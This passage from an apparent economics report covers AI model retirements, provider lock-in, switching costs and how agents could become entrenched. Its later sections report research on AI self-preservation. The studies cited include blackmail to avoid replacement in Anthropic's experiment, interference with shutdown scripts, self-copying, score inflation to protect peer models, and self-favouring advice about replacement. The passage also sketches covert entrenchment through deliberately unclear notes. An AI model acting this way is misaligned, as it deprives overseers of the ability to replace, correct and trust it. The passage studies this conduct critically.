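In *Fim de uma era*, Batista (2026) confirmed four days later that the shutdown had gone ahead but did not report how many applications failed, and nobody seems to have published a count. If developers behaved as they did after OpenAI's earlier six-month notices, they made most of their fixes after the shutdown.

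OpenAI scheduled the next group of shutdowns, which includes the original GPT-5 models and o3, for 11 December 2026. Some customers will pay more for the replacement OpenAI recommends. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million tokens sent and $2 per million received, and its recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, at $1 and $5.

If the distributor sends 400 million tokens a month and receives 40 million, its monthly bill would rise from $180 to $600. A provider can therefore raise what a customer pays by retiring the cheap model, without changing any prices. This resembles hold-up, except that the distributor could choose GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and pay $60 if Luna was good enough. It would need to test Luna to find out, and a distributor without tests would probably accept the recommended model and the higher bill.

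### Users who refused to let go

Customers once made a provider postpone a model's retirement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it would shut down the older GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying ChatGPT customers could keep GPT-4o (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move important uses, such as generating creative ideas, to another model.

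OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day, according to OpenAI figures in eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. A petition to bring it back had almost 21,000 signatures when TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* appeared. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it had led them to resist its retirement.

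The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. They came mainly from individuals who were personally attached to the model, and a distributor is unlikely to feel that way about its purchasing agent. Still, they show that a provider will keep a model going for a while if enough customers object, even if those customers are a tiny share of the total.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, though not to keeping retired models running. It also interviews models before retiring them and keeps a report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the commitment but suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if the company ceased to exist.

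Preserving a retired model helps a customer only if Anthropic decides to run it again. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. The company made an exception for the popular Claude Opus 3, which it had retired on 5 January 2026, but promised nothing similar for later models. A distributor that discovered in March that it had forgotten to record the old model's decisions could not count on regaining access to record them. The knowledge does still exist in the preserved model, so a provider could sell access to it.

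### Turnover or a forced upgrade?

Retirement could be a safeguard against entrenchment. Providers retire a model version within a year or two, however much customers depend on it, whereas a human manager may stay for twenty years because the board cannot face replacing her. Every retirement also makes customers find out what their software relies on, and Tursio's second migration was easier because of the first.

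Retirement should also make it easier to leave the provider. Suppose moving to a rival normally costs the distributor $80,000 and staying costs nothing. If a retirement means the distributor must spend $30,000 on tests and new prompts even to stay, leaving costs only $50,000 more than staying. A customer with a fine-tuned model has even less reason to stay, because it loses the training whichever provider it chooses next.

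In Kim's data, however, few customers switch providers when a model is retired. Of the 2,236 migrations whose commit messages named the new model, 8 percent moved to a different provider and another 16 percent added a second provider alongside the first. The proportion that left was the same whether or not developers reported a breakage. Kim therefore calls retirement "a forced upgrade funnel."

Customers who stay with a provider are not necessarily locked in. Hong and Rezende's research on Windows servers showed that customers may repeat a choice because they like the product, and a provider's newest model is often a good one. But in Kim's study, 94 percent of the migrations changed source code, and most of the simple ones needed only a few lines. Developers replaced one model name with the next and rarely mentioned tests, so many of them probably never compared the new model with a rival's.

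Most of what makes the purchasing agent hard to replace also survives retirement, because its notes, scripts and logins pass to the next version. A bad habit that came from the notes would persist, while one that came from the model itself might disappear, though a successor from the same provider may have learned it too.

There is therefore a good case that retirement enforces turnover of model versions, but only a weak case that it enforces turnover of providers. Under planned rotation, which a later section considers, the organization chooses the date and the successor. The distributor could still get some of the benefit of rotation from a retirement, because it has to test the provider's next model on old orders anyway, and running the same tests on a rival's model would cost little more.

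## How hard is it in practice to change AI provider?

Changing the model inside a working application usually takes a company weeks, and nearly half of the companies that do it have to rework the application or go back to the old model. Leaving a provider altogether, including its harness and memory, is probably harder, but there is little direct evidence of how long it takes. Many companies add a second provider and keep the first.

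### What executives expect

In early 2026, the automation company Zapier surveyed 542 American executives and other decision-makers at organizations that paid for at least one AI product. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt* (Flanigan, 2026) reports that 89 percent believed they could change AI vendor within four weeks, and 13 percent thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms. Of those, 42 percent reported a smooth transition, and 58 percent said the move had failed or taken much more effort than expected.

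About 38 percent of all respondents had been through a difficult migration, but only 11 percent did not expect to be able to switch within four weeks. At least 27 percent had therefore had a difficult migration and still expected to be able to switch that quickly. They may be overconfident, as Flanigan suggests. But a migration can take three times the planned effort and still finish in three weeks, and a firm that has moved once may be faster the next time, as Tursio was. The survey also combines failures with overruns, so it doesn't show how many firms gave up.

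Zapier also asked what would happen if the respondent's main AI vendor stopped its service the next day. Only 6 percent said they could carry on without interruption, and 47 percent said at least one key function would stop working properly. 27 percent relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. These answers measure how much firms depend on having a vendor, not how much they depend on a particular one. Most firms would also be in trouble if their electricity supplier cut them off overnight, even where switching suppliers is easy.

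Some parts of an agent are easier to move than others. Stacklok sells a platform for running agents on any provider's model. According to its *How to thrive in a multi-model world*, a company can now move its tools, because the connections to them are becoming standardized, but it may still lose its agents' accumulated context and evaluation history. Most providers keep these in their own formats.

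Zapier and Stacklok both sell products meant to reduce lock-in, so they benefit if customers worry about it. Stacklok credits AvePoint with the finding that losing their main vendor would disrupt a key function for 47 percent of executives. The number and wording match Zapier's finding, so this is probably the same survey and not independent confirmation.

### What happened when companies changed models

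*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those surveyed, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it.

| Result, among companies that replaced a model | Share |
|---|---|
| Took almost no effort | 13% |
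| Took at least a few weeks of additional engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| New model did as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

The survey did not record whether the new model came from a different provider, so many of these changes may have been upgrades within one provider's range. It also did not cover companies that decided against a change because it looked too difficult. If those companies had gone ahead, the results would probably have been worse.

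These changes took much longer than the edits Kim found on GitHub, where a typical simple migration added six lines. Many companies have installed a *gateway*, software between their applications and the model providers that lets engineers change the model by editing one line. But the application's prompts, tools and tests may still suit only the old model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that a new model sometimes "just maybe acts differently", and that executives are often wrong to assume a newer one will give better results. He thinks the choice of harness now affects results more than the choice among the leading models, so Box tests the two together.

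PayPal has changed the model in an application "many times", according to Ren Zhang, its head of AI product. Fine-tuning a smaller, faster model for a shopping agent improved its accuracy, but not by enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model. The theory of hold-up predicts this caution about investments that a company would lose by switching. But PayPal also said that fine-tuning needs a specialist team, so it might have cut back even if the work had carried over to new models.

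A few weeks of work is a more serious obstacle for a company that spends little on its model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at a price 20 percent lower than the version it replaced. Suppose a rival offered the distributor a similar saving. If the distributor pays $5,000 a month for its model, it would save $1,000 a month. If switching took six weeks of an engineer's time at $4,000 a week, it would cost $24,000. The distributor would need two years to recover that, and by then both models would probably be obsolete. A company that pays $100,000 a month would recover the same cost in about five weeks.

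Small customers are therefore easier for a provider to keep than large ones with similar applications. They get some protection if the provider charges everyone the same price, because a price high enough to exploit the distributor might drive the large customers away. Private discounts for large customers remove that protection.

Some companies don't change the model in an application that already works. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said he would happily let a small model finish a coding challenge that a larger one had started, but in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model". Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports that companies rely on established commercial models for production work and do not always deploy the latest. This may be sensible, because an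 application that already works well has little to gain from a better model.

### Adding a provider or leaving one

Providers' market shares have changed quickly, which seems to suggest that customers switch easily. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of what companies spend on calling models from their own software rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 percent and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the Anthropic figure.

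Google's share could have fallen even if every existing customer stayed, because new projects could have gone to other providers. Menlo Ventures also estimates that all company spending on using AI grew 5.4 times in the same year. If spending on model calls grew at the same rate, every $21 that companies spent with Google the year before would have become $49 this year. Google's revenue from model calls would have fallen only if the market had grown less than 2.3 times.

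Counting models in companies' code gives a different ranking. Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption Volume II* (2026) found that OpenAI's share of the models it detected fell from 44 to 35 percent, while Anthropic's rose from 4 to 11 percent. Snyk, a security company, scanned about 1.39 million code repositories from 3,044 customer accounts. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) points out that these customers had completed a particular scan and do not represent all companies. Nearly half of them had no declared model in their code because they used AI through other companies' products, so they could depend heavily on a provider without appearing in Snyk's shares.

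The *orchestration platform* a company builds on may matter more for lock-in than whose model it calls. This software coordinates the steps and tools of one or more agents, so it supplies much of the harness. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) counted the companies that used each provider's platform in August 2026 and those that named it as their main one.

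| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using the provider's agent platform | 75 | 45 |
| Of those, companies naming it as their main platform | 52 (69%) | 17 (38%) |
| Share of all 162 companies that named a main platform | 33% | 11% |

Anthropic had 55 percent of the spending on model calls in one data set but was the main platform for only 11 percent of companies in another. The samples differ, and a few large customers can dominate spending but not a count of companies. Both figures could also be right if many companies run Anthropic's models in a harness Anthropic didn't make. Those companies could switch models and keep the harness, while companies that build on a provider's own platform might have to replace both.

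The 69 percent does not prove that OpenAI's platform is harder to leave. Companies may build on it because they prefer it, as with the Windows servers that Hong and Rezende studied. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years and see which ones moved after a better alternative appeared. Market shares at two dates are not enough. VKTR, citing the payments company Ramp, reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business users for the first time in April 2026, but this does not show how many businesses left OpenAI, because a business that uses both counts as a user of each.

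Many businesses use several AI providers. The median company runs three orchestration platforms at once, partly to avoid lock-in and partly because companies do not fully trust any one vendor's security and permissions, according to *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026). In Kim's study of model retirements, twice as many projects added a second provider as switched providers.

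Having three providers does not by itself make any one agent easy to replace. If the distributor ran purchasing with one provider, invoicing with another and customer complaints with a third, the purchasing agent's notes would still be on only one platform. Moving purchasing to one of the other two providers would take less work than moving it to a new one, because the distributor already has contracts with them, its IT staff have approved their security, and some employees know how their agents behave. But the distributor has a real alternative only if another provider's agent can do the purchasing.

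Some companies keep control of the surrounding system. Emmanuel Frenehard, digital chief of the drug maker Sanofi, told IT Brew that he had avoided contracts under which a vendor would absorb the company's data. Instead, he built a central data store and an internal AI system with two suppliers. But Sanofi is still working out how to disentangle itself from outside vendors, and some of the agents it uses come with other business software and work only inside that software.

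### When customers have no choice

A *forced exit*, in which a customer loses a provider involuntarily, would be a better test than ordinary switching, because satisfaction and habit cannot keep the customer where it is. OpenAI seemed about to cause one in August 2026, just after SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several providers' models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It proposed to supply Cursor with no new models and to end its access on 12 November, after 76 days, the longest notice the contract provided for.

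Cursor would probably have coped with losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they served about 5 percent of user traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that programmers who wanted those models could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or go through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that a co-founder of Anthropic, a rival that stood to gain, promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

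But nobody had to leave, because OpenAI extended the access on 12 November without setting a new cutoff date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal makes OpenAI's GPT-6 models available in the tool and strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The case therefore doesn't show how long a migration takes or what breaks.

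The dispute provides some evidence about bargaining. OpenAI threatened to leave and got stricter terms, which looks like hold-up. But the original contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so both sides had foreseen this and agreed on what OpenAI could do. Cursor also had alternatives for the other 95 percent of its traffic, which must have weakened the threat. The companies did not disclose the financial terms or explain why OpenAI changed its mind.

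Earlier cutoffs did take effect. Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and two months later it revoked OpenAI's own access. AI Central's *Access Revoked* connects both decisions to Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing systems. A catering distributor does not compete with Anthropic, so it faces little direct risk. But the company that supplies its harness might compete with Anthropic, or a competitor might buy that company, and the distributor could then lose access to its model because of a dispute it had no part in.

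A provider's collapse can be worse than a cutoff. When Builder.ai, a platform once valued at $1.3 billion, failed in 2025, its customers could not reach systems and data they had built their operations around, according to Stacklok. Cursor's users, by contrast, would still have had their code and their tool. If the distributor's provider failed like Builder.ai while holding the only copy of the notes, the successor would have to start with nothing.

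Two other interruptions in 2026 could be more informative than the Cursor dispute. The US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for a time after its June launch. Records of what users replaced, how long it took and what broke would be more useful than any survey of expectations. The two cases would measure different things, because a customer who expects a model to return can wait, while an agency under orders has to find a substitute.

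### Federal agencies and their mainframes

Long before AI agents, American government agencies faced a similar decision when they bought mainframe computers. In a 1993 study of these purchases, the economist Shane Greenstein found that an agency was likely to buy from a vendor it already used, even after he accounted for other reasons the two might suit each other. The choice also depended on whether the new system was compatible with the agency's existing machines.

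A common technical standard could provide compatibility, which for the distributor means that the forty scripts run in a rival's harness. A standard would do much less to reduce the existing vendor's remaining advantage, which could come from staff who know its products or from officials who trust a company they have dealt with before. Some of that advantage may also be a lasting preference that Greenstein's data could not capture, as with the Windows servers.

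The comparison with mainframes probably overstates the difficulty of changing AI models. An agency that chose the wrong mainframe had bought an expensive machine, whereas the distributor rents its model and can test a rival's for a few dollars. The comparison may understate the difficulty of changing a whole agent, because an agent writes notes about the organization's suppliers, which a mainframe did not do.

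### Can agents do the migration themselves?

If agents can rewrite the scripts, convert the notes and test the connections, changing provider could become easy, and the problem described in the surveys would soon disappear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts this, except where customers cannot export context or other parties refuse to move.

Agents can already rewrite large programs quickly. A rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, took 11 days. But a program like Bun is unusually easy to check, because developers can run the same tests and JavaScript programs on the old and new versions and compare the results. Some of the distributor's scripts can be checked in a similar way, such as those that match invoices to deliveries, but no such test can establish whether the agent was right to press a supplier for a lower price in March.

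Suppose agents cut the $35,000 of labour in the distributor's original switching cost to $5,000.

| | Today | With automated migration | If the successor also starts with half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, reconnecting and testing | $35,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Output lost while the successor learns | $45,000 | $45,000 | $22,500 |
| Switching cost | $80,000 | $50,000 | $27,500 |
| Months to recover it if the successor ends up better by $2,000 a month | 40 | 25 | 14 |

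If only the labour were automated, the distributor would still wait two years to recover its money. To achieve the result in the last column, the successor would have to learn part of the job before taking over, for instance by reading the old notes and practising on past orders. Agents can do much of this too, but only with records the distributor can export.

A rival provider might even do the migration for free as a kind of opening discount, which would cost it little if its own agents could do the work. The incumbent would then have less room to raise its fee. But suppliers would still have to approve new logins, and the finance director would still have to decide how much to trust the new agent.

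The survey results also suggest that writing code is not the main bottleneck. Coding agents were already widely used in 2026. Menlo Ventures estimates that revenue from those sold by the AI labs grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Yet 70 percent of the companies that replaced a model needed at least a few weeks of engineering, and only 13 percent found the change almost effortless. Some of the companies replaced their model in late 2025, when the agents were weaker, and the work might have taken months without agents. Even so, more companies should have found the change that easy if coding had been most of the work.

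Choosing a replacement also takes judgement. The start-up Tetrate sells software that picks a model for each request, but its co-founder, Varun Talwar, told VentureBeat that it is not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Tetrate's customers first try automatic selection with one team, and make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

Cheap labour also encourages companies to build more things that they will later have to move. Kjell Carlsson of Gartner told IT Brew that AI tools are easy to start using, partly because vendors subsidize them, and that companies then have to maintain whatever their staff have set up. Some companies are building thousands of agents. If automation made each agent ten times cheaper to move, but the distributor had twenty agents instead of one, leaving its provider would cost twice as much. Replacing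 the purchasing agent alone would cost a tenth as much as before, so automation could make a single agent easier to replace even as the company became more dependent on its provider.

How far a company can rely on automated migration therefore depends on its tests. Kimberly Bloomston of 6sense said that her company's bank of evaluations turns changing a model "from a leap of faith into a regression test", meaning a check that what used to work still does. A distributor with similar tests could let agents attempt the migration overnight, reject the attempts that failed and try again. Without them, it would get a new purchasing agent sooner but would have to find the agent's mistakes in real orders.

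## Can entrenchment arise without intent?

An agent can become hard to replace even if it is loyal, its provider is honest and nobody in the organization has thought about it. This can happen because the agent learns on the job, because it makes choices that suit its current task, because the organization removes only the agents that are easy to remove, or because the provider's training and product design reward keeping customers. Models have also acted to avoid replacement in experiments, but those experiments did not involve building up knowledge or tools over time.

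This question needs a definition of intent that does not depend on what a model wants, if it wants anything. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a script that only it can follow. The entrenchment is a side effect if the agent would have written the same script even when doing so had no effect on its chances of being replaced, but intentional if it would have written a clearer one in that case.

### Learning on the job

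The purchasing agent's $15,000 monthly replacement gap could have arisen simply because the distributor gave it the orders. By handling them, the agent learned which suppliers deliver late, recorded this, and made better purchases the next month. Its rivals handled no orders, so they didn't learn this.

None of these steps requires disloyalty. Perfect notes would shrink the gap, but a successor might still need practice. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a large gap likewise remains at the level of investment that is best for the firm. Learning on the job is the least worrying route to entrenchment, because the distributor benefits from it every week and it slows down by itself. The agent has less left to learn once it has dealt with every supplier over a couple of holidays.

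### Choices that suit the day

An agent can make a series of sensible choices that together save less than they could have. Suppose each new script can run on either of two cloud services. On service A, the first script saves the distributor $100 a month, and each later one saves $10 more than the one before because it can reuse earlier code. On service B, the first script saves $80 a month, but each later one saves $30 more than the one before.

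An agent that picks whichever service saves more on each script will start with A. It will choose A again for the second script, because that saves $110 a month and starting on B would save only $80, and it will never switch. Ten scripts save $1,450 a month on A but would have saved $2,150 on B. B was the better choice for anyone who expected to write more than three scripts.

Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that early events shape the later outcome. In 1989 Brian Arthur used similar reasoning to show that a technology can win a market through early luck even if a rival would have served people better in the long run. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, says Paul David had already listed three conditions for it: the parts of a system must work together, a technique must bring greater returns the more widely people use it, and the investment must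 be hard to reverse. Railways met these conditions, and new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred a different one.

The purchasing agent's scripts meet the first two conditions because they depend on one another and share code. They meet the third less well, since agents can now rewrite a lot of code with little effort.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, replied that costly lock-in to an inferior option is much rarer than the theory suggests. Sometimes early events matter but the result is as good as any other. People may also regret a choice that is expensive to undo, even though it was sensible given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis see a real market error only when people could have known better and still ended up with the worse option, and they think this requires implausible assumptions.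 If a better option exists, somebody can usually profit by helping people move to it, such as a rival provider that migrates the distributor for free.

By this standard, service A was a reasonable choice if nobody could have foreseen ten scripts, and an error if the agent could have read about all ten in the distributor's plans. But the profit motive that corrects errors in a market may be missing inside a firm. A warehouse manager who noticed the problem would not keep the extra $700 a month. In the dictionary entry *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but admitted that less is known about nonmarket settings, which arguably include a firm's internal decisions.

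### Which services code-writing models choose

Models that write code often choose a cloud service before the customer has thought about it. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 programming requests covering 30 kinds of task, such as speech recognition, each with at least five service providers. When a request included no code, the models strongly favoured a few providers, especially Google and Amazon. When a request included code that already used one provider's service, the models switched it to another provider's in 2 percent of cases without being asked. In a separate test, 87 percent of participants did not notice such a switch.

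Zhang and colleagues do not know why the models prefer certain providers, because they could not inspect the training data. Self-interest cannot explain much of the pattern. DeepSeek's model used Google's service in 98.6 percent of its speech-recognition code, and DeepSeek gains nothing from that. Popularity does not fully explain the pattern either. Microsoft had 23 percent of the cloud market but appeared in only 2 percent of the models' code for cloud hosting.

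In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured how much models favor their own companies' services beyond what those services' general popularity would explain. They gave 13 models 20 kinds of job that several providers' services could do equally well, or nearly so. Ten of the models came from companies with a stake in one of those providers' services, and the other three served as a baseline. If the baseline models chose Google 30 percent of the time and a Google model chose it 45 percent of the time, the Google model's bias would be 15 points. The models wrote single pieces of code and, when working as agents, whole ten-file projects.

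| Model | Services it favoured | Bias in single pieces of code | Bias in whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

These were the three largest effects. In single pieces of code, four of the ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no significant bias towards their own side. In whole projects, all seven of the affiliated models that Catal and colleagues could test favoured their own side.

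Early choices also seemed to spread to unrelated files. Each project included four files whose jobs did not depend on the service in the first file. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, Google's share in those four was 90.3 percent. But the model chose Google for the first file about three-quarters of the time, so it may simply favour Google everywhere. The result for Qwen 3.6 Plus is more suggestive, though it comes from only a handful of projects. The model chose Alibaba, its own developer, for the first file in only 4.5 percent of projects, but in those projects Alibaba's share in the four unrelated files was 77.8 percent.

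Telling a model about the alternatives does not reliably reduce its bias. When Catal and colleagues listed them in the request, Nova Pro's bias in whole projects fell from 51 to 10.6 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6. A direct instruction works better. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, telling models to keep the service already in the code cut unrequested switches by about 20 points, on a set of requests that included many known to trigger such switches.

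Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) found similar gaps in how OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code answered open-ended questions about tools. For testing new features, Codex's first choice was Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27 percent of answers, while Claude Code never chose it first. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic had bought, in 63 percent of answers about JavaScript tools, compared with 13 percent for Codex. The Bun figures rest on 30 answers from each agent, and the study had no unaffiliated agent for comparison. Amplifying cautions that the amount of documentation or the training data could produce the same gaps. The company sells software makers research on when agents choose their products, so it benefits if they worry about these gaps.

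In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) found that the agents commonly chose to write custom code rather than use an outside product in 12 of 20 categories. A custom tool saves the distributor a software vendor's fees, but no outside programmer will have seen it before.

Models may also favour their own work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured options associated with themselves, and that attempts to correct this mostly failed. But Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no such bias when four models revised text they had written themselves. Neither study examined code maintenance.

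These experiments show that a model can commit a firm to a provider's services without anyone at the firm deciding to. They do not show that the model itself becomes harder to replace. Another company's model can maintain code that runs on Google's cloud, so if Gemini had written the forty scripts, the distributor would depend more on Google's cloud than on Gemini. Google would benefit from either kind of dependence. None of these studies measured the cost of switching, and Catal and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of intent.

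### Keeping the agents that are hard to remove

Selection can fill a firm with entrenched agents even if no agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the distributor runs twenty agents. Ten would cost $5,000 each to replace and ten would cost $50,000, though nobody planned the difference. Every year, half of each kind turn out to be worse than an available rival by $1,000 a month, or $24,000 over two years. The distributor replaces those that cost $5,000 to replace and keeps those that cost $50,000. If half of the replacements are of each kind, about 16 of the twenty agents will be expensive to replace after three years.

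A manager who looked only at the longest-serving agents would find most of them hard to remove and might suspect that they had entrenched themselves. Jenter and colleagues' explanation for poor long-serving chief executives works the same way.

The selection becomes more lopsided if the firm asks an agent for advice about its own replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model judged 1,000 cases twice with the same figures, once playing the system in use and once playing its proposed successor.

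Thirteen of the 23 models contradicted themselves in more than 40 percent of cases, voting to keep the old system when they played the incumbent and to replace it when they played the successor. As the incumbent, they often cited switching costs and risks that were not in the figures, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when they played the successor. The contradiction rate was 61 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

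Reluctance to switch can have causes other than bias. When models judged the same cases as outsiders, they also often kept the old system if the new one was only slightly better. But the most biased models' verdicts as outsiders matched their verdicts as successors better than their verdicts as incumbents. A low bias score is also not always a good sign. In a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by models with weaker results.

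The models may only have been playing the part in the prompt, as a sales rep would, but that makes little difference for selection. If the finance director asks the purchasing agent whether a rival should take over, the answer will probably favor the incumbent, especially when the rival is only slightly better. It may also favor models from the incumbent's provider. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89 percent of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent.

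### Rewards for keeping customers

A provider can also produce entrenching agents by rewarding retention. Suppose it tests two designs for an agent's notes, finds that 90 percent of customers renew with the first and 93 percent with the second, and adopts the second for everyone. The second design may have made customers happier, or it may have made leaving harder by writing terse notes that only the provider's own search software can use. The renewal rate would be the same either way, and the provider might never find out which explanation was right. Training could have the same effect if it reinforced whatever an agent did before customers renewed.

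The evidence that entrenchment can arise without intent is indirect. GPT-4o may be an example if, as a critic quoted by VentureBeat claimed, people resisted its retirement because it pleased them so well. But those people were attached to the model, and a purchasing agent would need to keep its customers in some other way.

A company can want lock-in even when its agent is indifferent to it, so the provider's intent has to be considered separately. Amplifying (2026) found that OpenAI's Dots defaults to OpenAI's own platform instead of outside services when it builds apps. This default could be a deliberate way to keep customers or just the quickest way to get an app running. Better evidence of intent would be a provider refusing to let customers export their notes when allowing it would cost almost nothing, or internal documents that gave lock-in as the reason for a design.

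Arnoldsen, Lesser and colleagues (2026) describe "cognitive lock-in" in *Do You Own Your Enterprise Cortex?*, an article from the consultancy BCG. This occurs when a company embeds its data and its ways of making decisions so deeply in one model or platform that replacing it becomes prohibitively difficult. They argue that lock-in requires no misconduct and can follow from rational decisions by both the provider and the customer.

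The argument is plausible. A provider builds memory into its agent because customers want an agent that remembers, and the distributor uses the memory because it saves money every week. The cost of leaving comes later, and the distributor may reasonably judge that the savings are worth it. But the article contains no data, and BCG advises companies on such problems. One of the article's warning signs is that staff can no longer explain the reasons for a decision. The distributor's staff might already be unable to do so because its buyers have moved to sales, whatever the provider intended.

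### Models that acted to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment on whether models resist replacement. Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model read emails showing that the firm would replace it later that day and that the executive responsible was hiding an affair. When the replacement had goals opposed to the model's own, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. When the replacement was a better model with the same goals, Claude Opus 4 did so in 86 percent of runs. Four of the 16 models never did in that condition. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model attempted blackmail.

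*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the model Grok 4 interfered about 90 percent of the time with a script that would shut it down. In a different experiment, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its successor in about 2 percent of tests. Later work has looked at models that protect other models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflating scores as one of their methods, which is a reason not to let one agent grade another when the second agent's continued use depends on the result.

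Critics object that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic largely agrees. It wrote them so that blackmail seemed the only option, and it revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. It also says it has seen no such behaviour in real use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a set of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the rarest motives for misbehaviour, at about 16 percent.

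Another criticism is that the models were confused. Migliarini and colleagues note that Rajamanoharan and Nanda attributed the shutdown results to conflicting instructions, since a model told to finish its task may not realize that allowing the shutdown comes first. But *The Law of Stop* also reports that models resisted more when the shutdown instruction was in the system prompt. Confusion alone would not predict this, because the system prompt normally takes priority over a user's message.

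*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends such tests, and Anthropic says it wants warning of problems before they occur in real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 19 studies, rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

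For entrenchment, the more important limitation is that the models in these experiments faced an immediate threat, to which they reacted with blackmail, sabotage or copying. None of them had months in which to write obscure notes or tangled scripts. Anthropic wrote that one could imagine misbehaviour over longer periods to prevent a threat that is not yet imminent, but did not test this (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

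Results from emergencies may not apply to gradual entrenchment. To entrench itself on purpose, the purchasing agent would have to work out that an unclear note today makes its replacement less likely next year, and act on this across thousands of separate tasks. That seems harder than exploiting a compromising email. It would also be much harder to detect, because a deliberately unclear note looks like an ordinary bad one.

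### How to tell the routes apart

An agent that acts to stay should behave differently from one that is merely useful or badly organized.

| Explanation | Builds more than the work needs | Documents less clearly where replacement is likelier | Changes when it learns of its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | No | No | Only to help with the handover |
| Choices that suit the day | Sometimes, by accident | No | No |
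| Selection | No, though the oldest agents cost most to replace | No | No |
| Rewards for retention | Probably, for many customers | Possibly | Possibly |
| The agent acts to stay | Yes | Yes | Yes |

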